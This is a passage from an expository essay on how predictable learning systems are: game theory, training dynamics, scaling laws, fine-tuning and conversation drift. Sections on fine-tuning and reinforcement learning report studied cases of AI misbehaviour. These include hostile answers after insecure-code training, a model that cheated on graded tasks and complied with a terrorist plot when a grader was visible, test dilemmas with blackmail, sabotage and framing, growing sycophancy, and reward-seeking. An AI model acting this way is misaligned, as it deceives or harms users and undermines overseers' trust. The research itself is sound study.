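Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) proved that in some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning method they use. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so the loser either predicted the opponent's coin incorrectly or did not choose the best reply to that prediction.

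The players could escape by choosing at random with equal odds. Foster and Young ruled this out by supposing that the payoffs differ slightly from the standard ones, by amounts the opponent doesn't know. A rational player then almost never finds two moves exactly equally good, and so has no reason to randomise. Foster and Young showed that the players' forecasts continue to be substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

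The argument resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem, in which a program does the opposite of what a predictor forecasts. It applies only to forecasters who are part of the game. An outside observer who knew both players' rules and beliefs could predict every move by simulating the game. Foster and Young later found that players who are only approximately rational can come close to equilibrium most of the time, so the impossibility depends on perfect rationality.

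### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can alter events even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt called this "performative prediction" in 2020. Suppose an app predicts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road if the prediction is high. Let the actual delay, in minutes, be

delay = 40 − c × (predicted delay)

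where c measures how strongly drivers react. Each day the app uses yesterday's actual delay as its new prediction. With c = 0.5 and a first prediction of 40, the actual delays are 20, 30, 25 and 27.5, and they converge on about 26.7. With c = 1.5 and a first prediction of 20, they are 10, 25, 2.5 and 36.25, so the app's corrections make its errors larger.

Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges on a stable point if the data change only slightly when the model changes, compared with how sharply the best model is defined. At that point, the model is the best one for the data it helps produce. If the data change more strongly, retraining may never settle.

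The failure at c = 1.5 comes from the method of adaptation. A correct forecast is still possible, because a forecaster who knew how drivers react could solve the equation and announce 16 minutes, and the delay would be 16 minutes. Matching pennies has no such solution, because a player must choose heads or tails, with nothing in between. Keeping the forecast secret avoids the problem in both cases, but drivers can't use a secret forecast.

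### Data that do not exist yet

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot modelled on a teenage girl. Dhar recounts in *How can we control intelligent systems no one fully understands?* that within 24 hours users had it producing pro-Hitler and sexual messages, and that Microsoft quickly withdrew it. For Dhar, the episode shows how hard it is to control adaptive learning machines in complex environments.

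Tay is weaker evidence for the effect of adaptation than it looks, because some of its worst messages required no learning. Users had discovered that they could tell it to repeat their words. To the extent that Tay did learn from its users, though, its behavior was uncertain for a reason unrelated to chaos or difficult mathematics. Its responses would be determined by future messages, and the designers could not know what people would say to it.

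This can happen even to the simplest adaptive rule. Let θ measure how friendly a program's replies are, from −1 to 1, and let it adapt by

θ(t+1) = 0.9·θ(t) + 0.1·u(t)

where u is the friendliness of the latest message. The rule for θ is linear, its memory fades, and small differences shrink at every step. If θ starts at 1 and the program receives twenty messages with u = −1, θ falls to −0.76. Anyone who had the messages could have calculated that exactly, but nobody had them before the release.

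Designers don't know the future inputs of a program with a fixed rule either, but if its memory also fades quickly, they can test it on many short input sequences before release, and the results will still apply a year later. Tests of an adaptive program describe only the rule it had at the time. To know how it will answer the same question after a thousand conversations, the designers would have to test it after every possible sequence of a thousand conversations. The same applies to software agents that rewrite their own stored notes. If θ has upper and lower limits, like the limit on the controller's gain, the designers can instead test the program across the whole permitted range. That is practical for one number whose meaning they know, but much harder for millions of numbers whose individual effects they don't understand.

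## How predictable is the training of a neural network?

Engineers who train a network on a fixed dataset have all the data before the run begins, which Microsoft did not when it released Tay. Such a run is a dynamical system with known inputs. Its state consists of the weights, any running averages the training program keeps, and its place in the data. Apart from rounding and random choices, the starting weights and the data determine the result in advance. In practice, the run is predictable only to the extent that someone can know that result without doing the run.

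### A network with two weights

The smallest network with more than one layer multiplies its input by two weights in turn, f(x) = w₁·w₂·x, so it can only compute linear functions. Suppose the output should equal the input, which means that w₁·w₂ should be 1, and let the loss be ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Gradient descent changes w₁ by −η·(w₁w₂ − 1)·w₂, and changes w₂ by the same formula with the weights swapped. If the weights start equal, they get equal corrections and stay equal, so a single number w describes both:

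w → w(1 + η − ηw²)

The network is linear in x, but this update rule is cubic in w because the correction to each weight depends on the other weight. Near the solution w = 1, each step multiplies a small error by 1 − 2η, so the error dies away if the step size η is between 0 and 1.

| Step size η | What w does |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Starting from 0.5, reaches 0.999 in four steps and settles at 1 |
| 0.9 | Overshoots 1, then settles there |
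| 1.2 | Ends up alternating between 0.731 and 1.140 |
| 2 | Moves chaotically between −1.414 and 1.414 |
| Above 2 | Grows without limit from almost every start |

At η = 2 the rule is w → 3w − 2w³. Substituting w = √2·sin θ turns the right-hand side into √2·sin 3θ, so each step triples the angle θ, much as each step of the logistic map doubles an angle. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 3, or about 1.10. Starting weights of 0.500 and 0.501 become −1.386 and 0.394 after seven steps, when the two networks multiply their inputs by 1.92 and 0.15. Learning can therefore be chaotic even if the function to be learned is linear. As with the logistic map, the long-run averages are still known. The product w₁w₂ averages exactly 1, the correct value, although the loss never settles.

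No engineer would choose η = 2 for this network. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, worked out the largest step size that still succeeds when the two weights start unequal. For almost every start, it is the smaller of 1 and

8 / (S + √(S² − 16(w₁w₂ − 1)))

where S = w₁² + w₂² at the start. From 0.5 and 0.5 the limit is 1, and from 3 and 0 it is about 0.42. Exactly at the limit set by the second expression, an arbitrarily small change in the starting weights can lead to a solution with weights of almost any size, or to the point where both weights are zero and learning stops. Measuring the start more precisely does not help.

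But every solution has w₁w₂ = 1, so all of them compute the same function. The forecaster cannot tell which solution training will reach, but a user would not notice the difference. Prediction becomes harder if the engineer adds a penalty for large weights, a common way to stop a network from fitting noise in its data. Liang and Montúfar show that the boundary between starts that succeed and starts that fail then becomes a fractal, with new detail at every magnification. They also found chaos in experiments on deep networks with real data.

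### The edge of stability

If a loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature c, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − ηc, and the error grows if c is above 2/η. A network's loss curves differently in different directions, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of networks as they trained. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size. Above this limit, gradient descent on a simple quadratic loss would diverge. The networks' loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods, while the sharpness stayed close to the limit. When the researchers reduced the step size, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new, higher limit.

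The two-weight network gives an idea of why this happens. At a solution, its sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is lowest when the weights are equal. Each step multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by

1 − η²(w₁w₂ − 1)²

so moderate errors make the weights more equal. Suppose they start at 3 and 0.34 with η = 0.25. The limit on sharpness is 8, but the nearest solution has a sharpness of about 9.1. The product w₁w₂ swings above and below 1 by growing amounts for about 17 steps. By then the swings have evened out the weights enough for the loop to become stable, and it settles at a solution with a sharpness of about 6.7.

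Real networks end up much closer to the limit than that. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out this difference in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* and construct another simple function whose sharpness does end just below 2/η.

The step size an engineer chooses roughly determines how sharp the solution will be, even though the next few values of the loss are hard to predict. In 2025 Cohen and others published equations for the path of the weights with the oscillations averaged out, and these equations accurately predicted long stretches of real training. The 2021 results apply most exactly to training that uses the whole dataset at every step, but large models train on small random batches, and their sharpness often stays further below the limit.

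### The boundary between success and failure

Training fails once the step size is large enough. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein mapped where this happens by repeatedly training small networks with slightly different settings. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), the networks had one hidden layer of 16 units and 272 adjustable weights, and were trained on 272 examples. Some of the maps varied the step sizes for the two layers of weights separately, one on each axis. A run counted as a success if the loss, scaled to start at 1, averaged less than 1 over the last 20 measurements.

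The boundary was fractal in every configuration he tried, with new detail at scales spanning more than ten powers of ten. Its fractal dimension D ranged from 1.17 to 1.98 (a smooth line has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2). The dimension determines how much it helps a forecaster to know the settings more precisely. If the settings are known to within ε, the share of settings with an uncertain outcome shrinks in proportion to ε^(2−D). With a smooth boundary, ten times the precision removes nine tenths of the uncertain cases. At D = 1.55 it removes about two thirds, and at D = 1.98 less than 5 per cent.

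Such a boundary does not require a complicated network. Sohl-Dickstein also found one in a deep network with no non-linear units and in a network trained on a single example. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced one by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss function, once the ripple was strong enough to give the loss extra dips. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* reports fractal-like boundaries in transformers, the type of network used in language models.

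An engineer can avoid most of the problem by choosing a smaller step size, well inside the region where training succeeds. But smaller steps slow training, so engineers are tempted to work near the boundary.

### Runs that start almost alike

Training settings that reliably succeed do not determine which of many possible networks a run will produce. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made extremely small changes to one of two otherwise identical runs. A change made early in training reliably led the runs to different solutions, but changes made later had rapidly diminishing effects.

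The distance between two networks' weights can overstate how different the networks are, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of 16 units can be arranged in about 2 × 10¹³ equivalent ways. Kwok and colleagues therefore compared the networks before and after matching up similar units. They also tested networks made by mixing the weights of the two. If the loss of these mixtures rises well above that of both originals, the two training runs have ended in separate valleys of the loss.

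Jonathan Frankle and colleagues had used a similar test in 2020. They copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on the same data in different random orders. Copies of ResNet-20, an image classifier, ended in the same valley if they were made at least about 3 per cent of the way through training. For ResNet-50, a larger classifier, the figure was about 20 per cent.

In the logistic map, a new error grows no matter when it occurs. Training is more like a ball on the ridge of a roof, the example Stein and Raidl use to illustrate sensitivity. A tiny push at the top decides which side the ball rolls down, and later pushes make little difference. A Lyapunov exponent averaged over an endless run would not reflect this sensitivity, because it is concentrated at the start.

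For language models, researchers usually compare runs with different "seeds", the numbers that determine the random starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to an existing family of models, which gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It compared test scores, internal activity and how the weights changed during training, and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and ten runs per size are enough to describe typical behaviour but not rare failures. If each run had a one in ten chance of going badly wrong, all ten would go well about 35 per cent of the time.

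### What repeats from run to run

In 2023 Keller Jordan studied repeated training runs of standard image classifiers and found that their true accuracy hardly varies, although each run gets different images wrong. Two networks that each misclassify 6 per cent of images could disagree about as many as 12 per cent of them. A buyer who needs an accurate classifier can ignore these differences, but they matter more to a person whose photograph the system has to recognise.

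Networks that score almost equally on one test can also differ widely on another. In 2020 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained the language model BERT further to judge whether one sentence implies another. They repeated this training 100 times, changing only the random seed. On test sentences like those in training, all 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The training data did not determine how a network would treat such pairs, so the result depended on chance.

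Loss is more regular than almost anything else about training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 language models:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is now the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling N cuts the second term by about a fifth. The research group Epoch AI later reanalyzed the results and got noticeably different constants but an equally smooth curve. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

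Before a training run starts, engineers can forecast the model's average loss over a huge number of predicted tokens, using far less compute than the run itself. This forecast doesn't show which tokens the model will predict correctly.

### Abrupt new abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to this gap in 2022. They listed tasks at which small language models scored no better than chance and models beyond a certain size suddenly did well. The smooth curve for loss had given no hint of when this would happen. A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if all ten are right:

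| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who counts correct digits sees steady progress, while someone who counts correct answers sees almost nothing and then a rapid rise.

This explains many jumps, but the jumps still matter, because a user who needs a correct sum can't use one with only eight of its ten digits right. The explanation also helps a forecaster only if someone has chosen the finer measure beforehand. For many abilities, such as finding a security flaw in a program, nobody knows what would count as partial success. Schaeffer and others found in 2024 that even scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, partly because they depend on the probability the model gives to each wrong option, which the overall loss does not measure.

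Researchers now disagree less about whether the jumps are real than about whether some gradual change gives warning of them. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues found tasks on which, at the same model size, some seeds produced networks that mastered the task and others produced networks that failed to learn it. As the models grew, the proportion of successful seeds rose gradually. A laboratory that trained one model at each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth curve by chance. To forecast such an ability, it would have to train several models at each size and estimate the probability of success, which is expensive for large models.

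In all these cases the coarse score can jump, and a forecaster has to look at finer measurements to see the jump coming.

### Can engineers foresee what further training will do?

After the main stage of training, engineers adapt a language model by fine-tuning it on smaller sets of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts, it suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and it named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class,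 fine-tuning did not produce this harmful behaviour outside programming.

Experts surveyed before publication had not predicted the result either, according to Edward Turner and colleagues, who later studied the effect in smaller models.

The effects of narrow training do not always spread like this. Astral Codex Ten also describes an experiment from August 2026 in which the AI company Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot as reliably as the ordinary version. It complied only when the researchers told it that a grader would score its answer and made the grader visible. Both experiments trained a model to do something bad in a narrow setting, and no theory available beforehand predicted which would have the wider effect.

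*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of removing one kind of bad behaviour. The tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and the starting version did so 22 per cent of the time. The obvious remedy, training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1 per cent.

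A much smaller dataset did as well. In its examples a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so they resembled the tests much less. While preparing this dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude more closely. This step was critical, as the rate was 19 per cent without it.

Kutasov and colleagues expected training on documents about those principles to help, and gave three reasons. When they combined these documents with stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. They could predict the direction of this effect but not its size, and they had not expected the obvious remedy to do so little. They acknowledge that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict what the same methods will do in new settings.

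The result of fine-tuning depends on the starting weights as well as the fine-tuning data, so an engineer who knows only the data lacks part of the state needed to predict it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained two models on documents that described different intended values, then gave both identical fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values.

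Good behaviour can also spread. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI mixed a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and fairness into a model's usual training. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests. Someone who had predicted a general improvement would have been right about most of the tests, but could have identified the nine exceptions only by running them all.

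### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Much of this further training is reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Traits that nobody rewards can grow along with the ones that earn reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection. If s measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability, then

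change in the average of s = covariance of ω and s

as long as the trait of each individual answer stays fixed. Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and that one step makes each of them 1.1 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises to 22 per cent, whether or not the reward had anything to do with flattery.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that learned multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and training rewarded the model for being correct, not for agreeing with the suggestion. When the suggestions were correct at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. It is easy to see why the model moved in this direction, since a random guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time. The equation closely tracked the size of the change,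 but it uses the model's probabilities after each step as well as before, so it can only describe a run afterwards, not forecast it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) goes further and forecasts a language model's training from measurements taken before it starts. If p is the share of answers that show some behaviour, the report's equation gives the rate at which the behaviour's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), change. The rate depends on how far answers that show the behaviour outscore the alternatives, in standard deviations, and on one constant for the training recipe. Here too, a steady underlying change looks sudden. If the log-odds rise by 0.05 at each step, a behaviour that begins in 1 per cent of answers is still below 10 per cent after 45 steps, but reaches 50 per cent at step 92 and 99 per cent at step 184.

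The researchers estimated the constant from a single run and then forecast the gain in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation between forecast and actual gains was 0.79, so the forecasts explained about 62 per cent of the variation. The same method correctly predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

Biologists call this kind of rule a replicator equation, and the two players who learned rock-paper-scissors in the last section also followed one. Their learning never settled because each player kept changing the other's payoffs. A fixed scoring system doesn't change a language model's payoffs this way during training, but one that learns alongside the model can.

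The weights can change in a surprisingly regular way during training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studied eight models and seven training methods, and found that one simple component of the change in the weights accounts for over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning. This component moves along a nearly straight line. Extending that line from an early part of the run gave estimates of the final weights up to 2.5 times sooner, and these estimates kept more than 96 per cent of the performance.

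All these forecasts concern behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally and that someone has thought to measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims at a more general theory. It breaks the change in a trait into separate training pressures, so that researchers can measure which of them makes a harmful trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to predict that more varied training is more likely to produce reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does that. In the simplified model, sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. Designers need this type of prediction because it links a choice made before training to the general character of the result. How well it holds for large models will depend on how many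 other pressures act at the same time.

### Is learning opaque by nature?

Stein and Raidl doubt that such work can ever remove the surprises. They argue that training is essentially a complex system, and that it is hard to understand because it is sensitive to the initial weights and the data, and because the weights and the slope of the loss affect each other. They think some of this opacity may be irreducible, since no network could learn in the same way without these properties.

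Stein and Raidl concede that researchers have full access to training, whereas a meteorologist never has the exact state of the atmosphere or the exact rule it follows. The code, settings and data describe the training process completely. But Stein and Raidl think researchers lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee the general character of a run without calculating it, and to design runs that behave as intended. This is very close to what Loosemore had in mind, so the argument deserves a careful test.

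Engineers draw a network's starting weights at random, and Stein and Raidl's evidence on these weights concerns the strategy that sets the range or spread of the random numbers. They cite a 2015 experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues, in which a network failed to learn with one spread and succeeded with another. Stein and Raidl consider this a small change because only one parameter of the distribution differs, but that parameter applies to every weight in the network. The successful strategy makes each weight about 1.4 times as large as the earlier one did. In a network with 30 layers of rectified linear units, the earlier strategy halves the average squared signal at each layer, so the typical signal shrinks by a factor of about 33,000 on its way through, which is hard to call small. He and colleagues also derived the right spread mathematically before the experiment, so the designers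 foresaw the general character of the run.

They also cite experiments by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio in which two strategies differed by up to 12 percentage points in test error. That gap came from one artificial task with simple shapes. On handwritten digits, the same two strategies differed by about 0.1 percentage points. Kwok and colleagues provide much better evidence of sensitivity, since they separated training runs with tiny changes, though a network that ends in a different valley need not be less accurate.

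Stein and Raidl argue that feedback prevents researchers from deriving useful equations for the weights of a realistic network, so they have to rely on experiments, with the usual problems of biased design and misused statistics. Those problems are real, but feedback alone does not rule out a solution, as the adaptive controller with one adjustable gain showed. To support their claim that useful equations are hard to find, Stein and Raidl cite the 2025 work by Cohen and others, but that work goes on to supply such equations for the averaged path of the weights. Stein and Raidl allow for this possibility when they suggest that looking for the right level of coarse description may be promising.

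An experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang (2017) illustrates sensitivity to data. An invisible change to one training image flipped a classifier's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Nobody could have foreseen this by looking at the image, but Koh and Liang could predict it because they had calculated which alteration would do the most damage. Almost any other invisible change would have had little effect. Koh and Liang also retrained only the last layer of the network, a problem simple enough for standard mathematics.

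None of the three properties makes a system permanently opaque. The logistic map will always be sensitive to its starting value, yet mathematicians understand it completely. Stein and Raidl have a stronger case about present practice. Engineers still choose many settings by trial and error, and the insecure-code experiment surprised people who had access to every weight and training example.

Full access also helps less with the largest models than one might expect. It means engineers can always find out what a training recipe does by running it, but a complete rehearsal takes as much compute as the run itself, so they rehearse on smaller models and extrapolate. This works well for the loss, which they know how to measure and which changes smoothly with size. It does not reveal traits that are absent from the small models or that nobody has thought to test for.

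## Do language models become less predictable as they remember and adapt?

A company usually stops changing a language model's weights once it releases the model, so every user gets the same fixed function. The function takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. A 500-word answer takes several hundred rounds.

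This feedback loop gives a model with fixed weights most of the properties discussed so far. The program applies a non-linear function repeatedly, and the context window acts as memory because each new token depends on the text already in it.

Whether such a model adapts depends partly on how "adaptation" is defined. If the context contains three English words, each followed by the same word spelled backwards, the model will probably reverse a fourth. Without the examples it would have done something else with that word, but its weights are the same in both cases. It is simplest to treat the context as memory and use "adaptation" only for changes that outlast the conversation. Many such changes occur in agents, which are models that a program runs in a loop with access to tools such as a file system or a web browser.

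| Use of the model | What it remembers | Lasting adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One question, one answer | The question and the answer so far | None |
| Conversation | All earlier turns that fit in the context window | None |
| Agent that keeps notes | Notes from earlier tasks as well | Yes, in the notes |
| Model that trains on its own output | The training has left traces in the weights | Yes, in the weights |

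### Variation with sampling switched off

Most of the variation that users notice is deliberate. The program normally picks the next token at random, using the model's probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. A token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73 per cent chance of being picked at T = 1 and an 88 per cent chance at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

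In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported 1,000 runs of a large Qwen3 model at that setting with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

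The texts vary because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines traced the variation to the way a server handles requests from many users in batches, because the size of the batch determines the order in which the server adds numbers. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. The calculation is deterministic, but its result depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see. When Thinking Machines rewrote the software so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26.

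In a language model, a rounding error usually has no effect on the text, because the highest-scoring token stays the same. It can change the text only where the top two tokens are almost tied, and the changed token then becomes part of the input to every later step. In the logistic map, by contrast, nearly every small difference grows.

Overall scores vary much less than the wording. *MemCode* (2026), which presents a memory system for agents, reports six runs at temperature 0 on the same 1,540 questions, with accuracy ranging from 77.9 to 78.7 per cent. If each question had independently had a 78 per cent chance of being answered correctly in each run, the scores would have spread about three times as widely. Most questions must therefore have had the same result in nearly every run.

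### The same task in one message or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) compared how language models perform when they receive an instruction all at once and when they receive it in pieces over a conversation. It used 600 instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic. In the conversations, a second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is 5 hours, but a model that hasn't yet been told about the melting may say 3 and later have to abandon that answer.

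Fifteen models each attempted every instruction ten times in each condition. Spreading an instruction over several turns lowered average performance by 39 per cent. Giving all the pieces in a single message lowered it by only about 5 per cent, so splitting the instruction into pieces caused little of the drop.

The researchers also measured variation between runs. For each set of ten scores, they called the 90th percentile the model's "aptitude" and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its "unreliability". Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. They concluded that the models had mostly become less reliable rather than less able.

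That conclusion depends partly on the measure. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, with scores of 0 or 100, and for those both figures follow from the chance of success. By the usual formula for percentiles, the gap is 0 if all ten runs agree, 10 if one differs from the rest, and 100 if the smaller group has two or more. A model with the same chance of success on every instruction would get these averages:

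| Chance of success | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 12 |
| 80% | 100 | 65 |
| 65% | 100 | 92 |
| 50% | 99 | 98 |

A fall from 95 to 65 per cent would leave aptitude unchanged and make unreliability almost eight times as large. But a lower average does not necessarily produce more variation. If the models had always failed on a third of the instructions and always succeeded on the rest, the gap would have been zero. The models often succeeded on some attempts at an instruction and failed on others, so the extra variation is real, even though the measure exaggerates how separate it is from the fall in performance.

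A smaller experiment with the temperature gives better evidence about feedback. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once, lowering its temperature from 1 to 0 cut the gap from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the instruction was spread over several turns, the same change cut the gap only from 35.8 to 29.7, with the simulated user kept at temperature 0. Laban and Hayashi explain that one different token in an early turn can lead to growing differences in later turns. The simulated user adds to these differences because it is also a language model and reacts to what GPT-4o wrote.

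Old answers also lower a model's average performance later in a conversation. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got all the pieces in one message, but 76.6 when it got them over several turns and then all of them again in a final message. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must account for most of the difference.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a fault in the models. They describe a method that considerably reduces the loss. Their explanation is compatible with the variation, because a model that has to guess what the user wants can guess differently each time.

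### Removing the model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, came closer to switching memory off. They ran the same kind of conversation at temperature 0, then replayed the user's messages with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final answer, with only its memory of its own words changed.

Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the researchers blanked the replies. Some individual scores changed much more, in both directions. On pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures, so about a quarter of the outcomes flipped. Some would also have flipped in an unedited rerun, because the results were not fully repeatable even at temperature 0. When the researchers repeated 60 edits that had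 produced large effects, 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

They also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64 per cent of these, removing a single reply improved the result. The reply's distance from the final message made almost no difference (correlation −0.005), so a model's early mistake can matter as much as a recent one. A system with fading memory would respond less to older inputs, but there was no sign of that over the handful of turns in these conversations.

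Newer models did somewhat better when the instruction was split over several turns. Average scores fell by 0.137 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o. A smaller fall in average score does not necessarily mean that a model varies less.

### When errors cause more errors

If a model had the same chance p of getting each step right, and could not correct itself, the number of steps it could complete with an even chance of no mistakes would be

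H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Nobody could predict when a particular run would fail, but the odds would be easy to calculate.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that p does not stay constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named a word at every turn and asked for the running total. Accuracy fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers wrote false histories in which the model appeared to have made a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were affected too. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history contained no mistakes, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy.

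This is positive feedback, like the rising gain in the adaptive controller. But earlier mistakes did not affect "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In a separate test of how many steps a model could carry out in one turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and the next best model 432.

Thinking didn't help in Laban and Hayashi's experiment, where the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. The difference may come from the tasks. A model keeping a running total can check it against the list, but a model that guesses at something the user left out can't check its guess until the user supplies the information.

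Conversations can also drift without getting steadily worse. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models moved from reference behaviour over many turns. The distance levelled off instead of growing without limit, and reminders of the goal reduced it. A stable system with a little noise behaves this way because each turn adds some error while part of the old error fades, and the two effects soon balance.

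### Are long runs more erratic?

Current agents may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and take dozens of actions on a single task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail at such tasks fail in the same way each time. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0 for perfectly consistent errors to 1 for perfectly inconsistent ones.

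On a pass-or-fail test, a model that passes with probability p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its incoherence is p. Over many tests, incoherence is the chance that a failed test would pass on a second attempt. It therefore describes variation between runs only where a run has failed.

Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This was true of science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, for models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained the result. But among answers to the same question, those longer than the median were also more incoherent than the shorter ones. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the difference in incoherence was not just a difference in average performance.

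Length may not cause the variation, however, because a model may reason for longer in the runs where its answer is less certain. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length were the main cause, incoherence should have risen.

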